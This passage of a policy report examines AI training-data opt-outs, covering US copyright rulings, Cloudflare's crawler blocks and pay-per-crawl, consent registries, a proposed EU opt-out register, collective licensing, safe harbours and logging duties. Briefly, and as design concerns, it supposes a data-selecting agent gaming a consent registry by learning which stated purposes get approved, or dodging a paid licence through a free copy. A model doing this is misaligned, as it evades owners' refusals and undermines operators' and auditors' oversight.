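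Cloudflare advises operators to save the amount charged for each page, which is enough to check a bill but not to prove a right to train. For each article, the operator would also need to keep the address and date, the licence file as it stood that day, the token with its expiry date, and the use the licence allowed. If the licence charges for every training use, the operator also has to record the number of training runs after the download.

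### What US courts have decided

In the United States, the cost of using an unlicensed copy depends largely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other. One of them, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the training was fair use but the pirated library was not. Anthropic later settled for about $3,000 a book.

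In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on the narrower ground that the authors had not produced evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought such evidence would exist in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works, and that training without permission would then be unlawful.

Neither judge counted lost fees for training licences as market harm. A federal court in Delaware took the opposite view in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in February 2025. It rejected fair use for a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool, and it took into account a potential market for AI training data. An appeals court agreed to review the decision. If other judges follow the Delaware approach, pay-per-crawl and RSL could affect court rulings as well as prices, because working markets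 make lost licence fees easier to prove.

US law also forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Ziff Davis, one of RSL's backers, argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. In that ruling, he didn't decide whether the copying infringed copyright. A publisher whose server withholds a page until somebody pays has a better argument that it controls access.

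Website terms give owners uncertain protection. US courts usually enforce them only if the visitor had notice of them and agreed to them, which is easier to show when the visitor clicked "I accept" than when the terms were linked at the bottom of a page. Even then, copyright law may override the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup dismissed X's scraping claims partly because its terms would have given it control over posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

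An agent that never opened the licence file may not have agreed to anything. There is much better evidence of agreement when an operator registers with an RSL server and requests a token for stated terms.

These are all trial-court rulings, which do not bind other judges, but they suggest that a licence buys different things in the EU and the United States. In the EU, a valid reservation removes the general permission to mine, so a commercial developer needs the licence for the training itself. In the United States, a developer with lawful access may not need permission to train, so the licence is worth paying for mainly because it gives access to a blocked page and removes the risk of a lawsuit. Without the block, the magazine in the example would have much less to sell.

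### Who else is shut out

Blocks and prices affect many collectors besides AI companies. More than 3.8 million domains used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt in September 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). The file disallows Common Crawl's crawler, which also keeps those domains' pages from researchers who use the archive. A site owner can let a crawler in free of charge, but must know that it exists and take the time to make an exception.

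Prices disadvantage small collectors most. A large company might pay $460,000 for a crawl or negotiate directly with publishers, but a university group could do neither. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Signed identity similarly favours larger collectors. Cloudflare concedes that its system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

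The September settings also favour companies that already run search engines. Under "Disallow AI Training", a new developer's training crawler gets nothing, while Google's crawler still collects the page. Cloudflare itself argued in July that using one crawler for both search and AI training gives established search companies an unfair advantage. Blocking Google as well would have removed this advantage, but the sites would have lost their search visitors.

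Cloudflare gains influence over both sides. It classifies bots, sets defaults, verifies identities and handles payments. Weiss and colleagues report that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers, and that its aims include offering tools that "create scarcity". The Internet Governance Project's *Cloudflare Declares Content Independence* (2025) describes the default block as a new phase of "data enclosure", in which control over access to data shapes competition in AI.

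This role is defensible because a photographer cannot negotiate with Google or maintain a list of every crawler, and Cloudflare offers its bot controls even on its free plan. RSL could also spread the power more widely, because any publisher or agency may run a licence server. That is still mostly a possibility, since the public list has only one server.

Existing copies limit what these tools can do. A block that the photographer turns on today can stop the next user of CommonPool's link list, but it has no effect on copies that others already hold, including the free data set an agent finds when looking for a way to save $40.

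## Proposals to replace or repair the opt-out

Refusing, blocking and charging all require the photographer from the earlier examples to act first. Some critics would therefore require developers to get her consent before training on her work. Others would keep the opt-out and add a public register of refusals, legal protection for developers who respect them, or a duty to record what a collector found.

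### The case for asking first

*The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, by the composer Newton-Rex (2024), lists ten practical failures. Several have already come up, such as crawlers that appear faster than anyone can block them and copies on sites the owner doesn't control, which Rasin (2025) also raises.

Newton-Rex also objects to the work that opting out takes. He has published recordings on eight platforms, and sheet music and articles on many others. He would have to opt out on each one, and again for every new work. An owner who opts out after a training run has started must wait for the next run, perhaps a year or more, for the opt-out to take effect. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was still in use in November 2024, so an opt-out made between those dates had no effect on it.

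He also argues that few people opt out because most don't know they can. In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI developers must ask permission. Yet when the music company AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because the AudioSparx members were judging a particular deal that some may have liked.

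Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argues for explicit opt-in backed by legislation. Its best precedent is the US copyright act of 1998, which led to tools such as YouTube's Content ID. This shows that a legal duty can push companies to build the technology they need. The article also compares opt-in with the GDPR, which it says requires people's consent to data collection. This comparison is weaker because AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest" rather than consent. According to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright*, a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee also found the opt-out ill-suited to AI training.

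The main objection to requiring licences is the burden of asking for permission. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta financed, calls a licence for every item a major barrier and prefers standardised opt-outs. He warns that countries with strict rules will lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. Although Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that creators should receive more, it also concludes that individual licensing cannot reach most of the content that models learn from. For example, developers have no practical way to ask permission from someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 under a nickname.

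Opt-in would at least give a data-selecting system a simple rule, which is to skip any work that has no recorded permission. The system would no longer have to decide what a missing opt-out means, but it would still have to distinguish a real permission from a wrong licence tag.

### Consent that depends on the use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI also want nothing used without the owner's agreement, but they think a single yes or no to training is too crude. An owner who says yes has no further control over how long people use the model or what they make with it. The researchers would therefore ask the owner for consent again when somebody uses the model to generate something and when that person distributes the result.

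One proposed design has two agents and a database of owners' conditions, called the Consent Registry. In its example, a user asks a music generator for a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" with the voice of the singer Grimes.

1. The User Intent Agent reads the request and picks out the song and the voice.
2. The Opt-in Agent looks both up in the registry.
3. The registry has no entry for the song. For Grimes, it returns a permission to use her voice in combination with the user's own material.
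4. The Opt-in Agent compares the request with these conditions and refuses, because the user wants to combine the voice with somebody else's song. The missing entry for the song would also have been a reason to refuse.
5. The User Intent Agent explains the refusal and guides the user towards a request that would pass, such as one with the user's own recording and lyrics.

Grimes's conditions come from a real pilot scheme. If a request passes, the system logs the result, credits the owner and makes her eligible for payment. Owners can change or withdraw their conditions, set time limits on them and see who has made requests.

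Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how accurately software could make these checks. A song may have several owners who disagree, and famous artists would gain most because users ask for them by name. A user who asks for "anime style" names nobody whose consent the system could check.

If a model has learned from the photographer's pictures, a user can ask for "a heron at dawn" without triggering any query about her. The check at generation protects her name and recognisable works better than it protects her contribution to the training set, so she would still need a separate check before training.

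An agent could use the same registry for that purpose, although Hutiri and colleagues don't describe this. Before downloading a picture, it would specify which work it wants, how it plans to use it, whether that use is commercial and whether it intends to publish the data. If the photographer allows only non-commercial models that identify species, until the end of 2027, an agent collecting pictures for a paid bird-watching app would be refused.

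In the Grimes example, the user states the purpose and separate software checks it. A data-selecting agent would describe its own purpose and might learn which descriptions are approved most often, so its operator should fix the stated purpose before the run. The agent would also have to know whose work it had found, and it could not tell this from an unlabelled picture on a sharing site.

### A register that recognises the work

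In July 2026 the European Commission published a study of an EU-wide register of opt-outs that could identify unlabelled works. The study found the register technically feasible and proposed a pilot, according to Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*. In October, *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the CC licences, called for a standard for opt-outs and an EU register of them.

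Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains how the register would match copies. The owner runs software that computes a fingerprint from the file's content, creates a record and attaches her refusal. A developer who obtains a file computes its fingerprint the same way and looks it up. The fingerprint, called the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), combines several codes, including one for the content, one for similar meaning and one for the exact data, so the register can still match a picture after compression, cropping or a change of format.

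If the agent found a copy of the photographer's heron photo on a sharing site without its metadata, the fingerprint would lead it to her refusal. Spawning's registry of links would probably miss that copy. She could also change her answer for every copy by editing a single record.

The agent must have the file to compute its fingerprint, so this check cannot prevent the download. The study adds a separate filter that excludes refusing websites before a crawl. But an agent that stored the fingerprints could easily look them up again just before training, without revisiting any site.

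Matching will still miss some copies. Newton-Rex points out that content recognition fails on screenshots of text, bootleg recordings of concerts, and a composer's tune in someone else's recording. Paraphrases would be at least as hard to match.

A developer could accept looser matches to catch more copies. If this wrongly excluded one picture in 100,000, the developer would lose 128,000 of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures. Developers should lean towards excluding too much, because a missed match can leave the photographer's work in a model permanently.

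### Who may register a work

Under the study's plan, any rightsholder could register works. Individual creators could use a form, and large companies could upload records in bulk. The register would not "adjudicate ownership", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. A company could therefore claim old bird engravings that are in the public domain, or a magazine could register a photographer's picture with a different opt-out choice from hers. The study includes procedures for disputes, but someone would first have to notice the false record.

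Thomson and Eggert (2024), in *Expressing preferences for data use*, concluded that verifying who may state a preference is not practical at the scale of the web. They suggested that data users respect the preferences of everyone with a stake in the data. This rule would serve the photographer well, because the magazine could not overrule her refusal, but it would also allow a false claim to exclude the engravings.

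In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) propose leaving verification to organisations that know the works. Each sector could run its own register, and the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) would certify the registers and combine them in one search. Keller and Posth's pilot, CommonsDB, holds more than 6.6 million verified declarations. This is good evidence that the technology works, but the declarations cover public-domain and openly licensed works and probably attract fewer disputes than opt-outs would. A list of works that are free to use would also help an AI agent, which could confirm that it has permission instead of inferring it from the absence of an opt-out.

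The register has critics among both publishers and the technology industry. STM, a publishers' association, expects it to be expensive to build and maintain without settling whether AI companies will comply (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*). Writing for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) warns the Commission more generally against mandating ineffective opt-out mechanisms that make AI development more expensive, and prefers international standards (*Copyright & AI*).

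Even with a register, an agent would still have to make its other checks. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* notes that the register would complement existing opt-outs, so a work missing from it might still carry a valid refusal in robots.txt.

### Letting a collective body decide

A photographer who cannot register thousands of pictures might prefer an organisation to act for her. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding European Parliament resolution of 10 March, calls for voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators and small firms. An operator could then get permission to use many works through one agreement, and the agent would only have to check whether the agreement covered a source.

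For uses beyond training, such as AI answers, the resolution suggests presuming that a collective body represents press publishers, who could still choose to license individually. This would cover publishers who never respond to requests. But a publisher that had never heard of the body would have a decision already made on its behalf, like an owner who had never heard of robots.txt.

Other proposals focus on payment. Open Future suggests a collective payment tied to training AI models. Creative Commons suggests a levy to support the open information ecosystem, with no individual right to payment. Money from either could reach creators or projects that no AI company would negotiate with. But payment alone would not let the photographer refuse, and the European Parliament insists that developers respect refusals whatever licences are available.

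Creative Commons is also developing preference signals for communities and institutions that want to share knowledge under conditions. *Creative Commons Signals*, on the tracker datalicenses.pages.dev, lists them as in progress and reports that since May 2026 the organisation has described the work as including legal and governance measures. In Hutiri and colleagues' comparison of ten mechanisms, these signals are the only ones that apply to a whole collection. That would suit a museum's archive or a data set on a sharing site, but the comparison lists no defined AI preferences for the signals, so an agent has nothing to apply yet.

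### A safe harbour for developers who respect refusals

The US think tank ITIF would keep the opt-out and reward developers for obeying it. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, from March 2026, proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who meet set conditions. These could include respecting machine-readable opt-outs from website operators, filtering out sensitive personal information before training, and disclosing in general terms what types of data they used.

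ITIF argues that governments should regulate harmful outputs and leave training data mostly alone, because developers can hardly remove one item's influence from a trained model and strict rules drive development abroad. Its proposed safe harbour would give developers in the United States a reason to obey robots.txt, which is voluntary there. In the EU, respecting valid reservations is already a condition of the text and data mining exception. The proposal does not specify which legal claims the safe harbour would block, so its value to developers is hard to judge.

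Owners would still have to find out about the signals and set them. The British government faced this objection when it proposed a training exception with opt-outs in December 2024. According to Pinsent Masons, respondents said opting out across many platforms and copies would be impossible, especially for individuals and small firms. The government has since shelved the plan and is gathering more evidence.

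The safe harbour also has a gap for ready-made data sets. An operator whose agent downloaded the student's bird collection could respect every signal the agent encountered and still use the museum's photographs commercially. To close the gap, the safe harbour's conditions would have to require operators to trace a data set's sources.

ITIF addresses agents separately, recommending voluntary norms under which companies identify them, label their messages and let people ask for a human. These norms are sensible for an agent that telephones a restaurant, but less relevant to one that copies a photograph without contacting anyone.

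Other proposals for agents also do not fully address systems that choose their own training data. The "agents.txt" file that InSTA's developers suggested would regulate what an agent does on a site. The proposed ai.txt file, which Hutiri and colleagues include in their comparison, covers AI training and separately lists actions such as describing or translating a work, but it depends on the agent visiting the site. Kuznetsov and colleagues come closest with their proposal for delegated acceptance in Earth-science archives, which would bind a named operator to the publisher's terms before the download.

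### Records of what the collector saw

The European Parliament's resolution would make the collector do more of the work. It calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. For AI answers, which need continuous crawling, it would require crawlers to identify themselves and companies to keep detailed records. It would extend transparency to fine-tuning and to companies that deploy AI systems, which might include the operator of an agent that trains a small model for ten hours.

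The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) does not commit to any of these duties. It refers to the summary of training data that the AI Act already requires from providers of general-purpose models. The summary must list the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized providers must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If such a provider's agent scraped 3,000 sites, the summary would name only 150.

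The Commission also recommends that providers voluntarily answer owners who ask about particular domains. They can do so only if the agent kept a record. Neither institution asks for a copy of the signal that applied at the time of each fetch, but without one an operator could not prove what the owner's robots.txt file had contained. Suppose the photographer's site has no refusal on a Monday and she adds one on the Wednesday. A useful record might look like this:

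```
Work:       heron photograph, fingerprint stored
Fetched:    Monday 2 November 2026, 10:04, photographer's site
Signals:    copy of robots.txt stored; no refusal of training
Purpose:    model that identifies birds
Rechecked:  Friday 6 November 2026, 09:00
Result:     training now refused; picture deleted
```

A full log would need little storage. At one kilobyte per record, a ten-hour run that opened 1,200 pages would take up about a megabyte, and a live crawl of Craw4LLM's 46 million pages would take up about 46 gigabytes. The stronger objections concern confidentiality. A full log could reveal a company's methods, and a log of pages fetched for AI answers could reveal what its users had asked. The Parliament wants to protect trade secrets, but also states that merely naming the third-party content a company used does not disclose a trade secret.

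A dishonest operator could leave entries out of its logs. To discourage this, the Parliament proposes that if a provider has not met its transparency duties, courts should presume it used the work until it proves otherwise. If the owner wins, the provider would also pay reasonable legal costs. The presumption would spare the photographer from proving something only the provider can see. It could, however, be harsh on a small developer with honest but incomplete logs, who would struggle to prove that one picture was never in the training set.

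Records also need to be backed by a legal duty. Thomson and Eggert recall GEOPRIV, an IETF effort to keep data and the rules for its use together, so that anyone would notice if the rules were missing. GEOPRIV produced several specifications but failed, and they think this may be because no law required anyone to set or respect the rules.

### The proposals side by side

Nobody has tested these proposals on a data-selecting system, so the last two columns of the table are mostly deductions from their designs.

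| Proposal | Who must act | What happens by default | Can a model apply the rule alone? | How would a breach come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for training | The developer asks and the owner answers | No training | Yes, if it skips every work without a verified permission | The developer cannot produce a permission when challenged |
| Consent by use | The owner sets conditions and the operator declares the use | No use | Partly; the operator must fix the purpose, and people must settle conflicts between owners | A log shows a use that the registry had not approved |
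| Register of refusals | The owner registers and the developer looks up each file | Training allowed, unless another refusal applies | Yes for look-ups, no for ownership disputes | An auditor compares the training files with the register |
| Collective licence | A collective body and the operator negotiate | Depends on whether the body needs a mandate from each owner | Yes, once the operator has signed | The body audits the operator's reports |
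| Safe harbour | The owner refuses and the developer checks | Training allowed | Yes for coded signals on websites, not for the sources of a data set | A court asks the developer to prove that it met the conditions |
| Duty to keep records | The collector | Unchanged | A program can write the records, but the agent must not be able to edit them | Missing entries lead to a presumption of use |

Most of the checks in the last column require access to the operator's files. An agent could see from the register that the photographer had refused, but she could not find out whether the agent had looked. If the agent also had to log each look-up with the file's fingerprint, an auditor could search the log for the fingerprint of her heron photograph without a copy of the whole training set.
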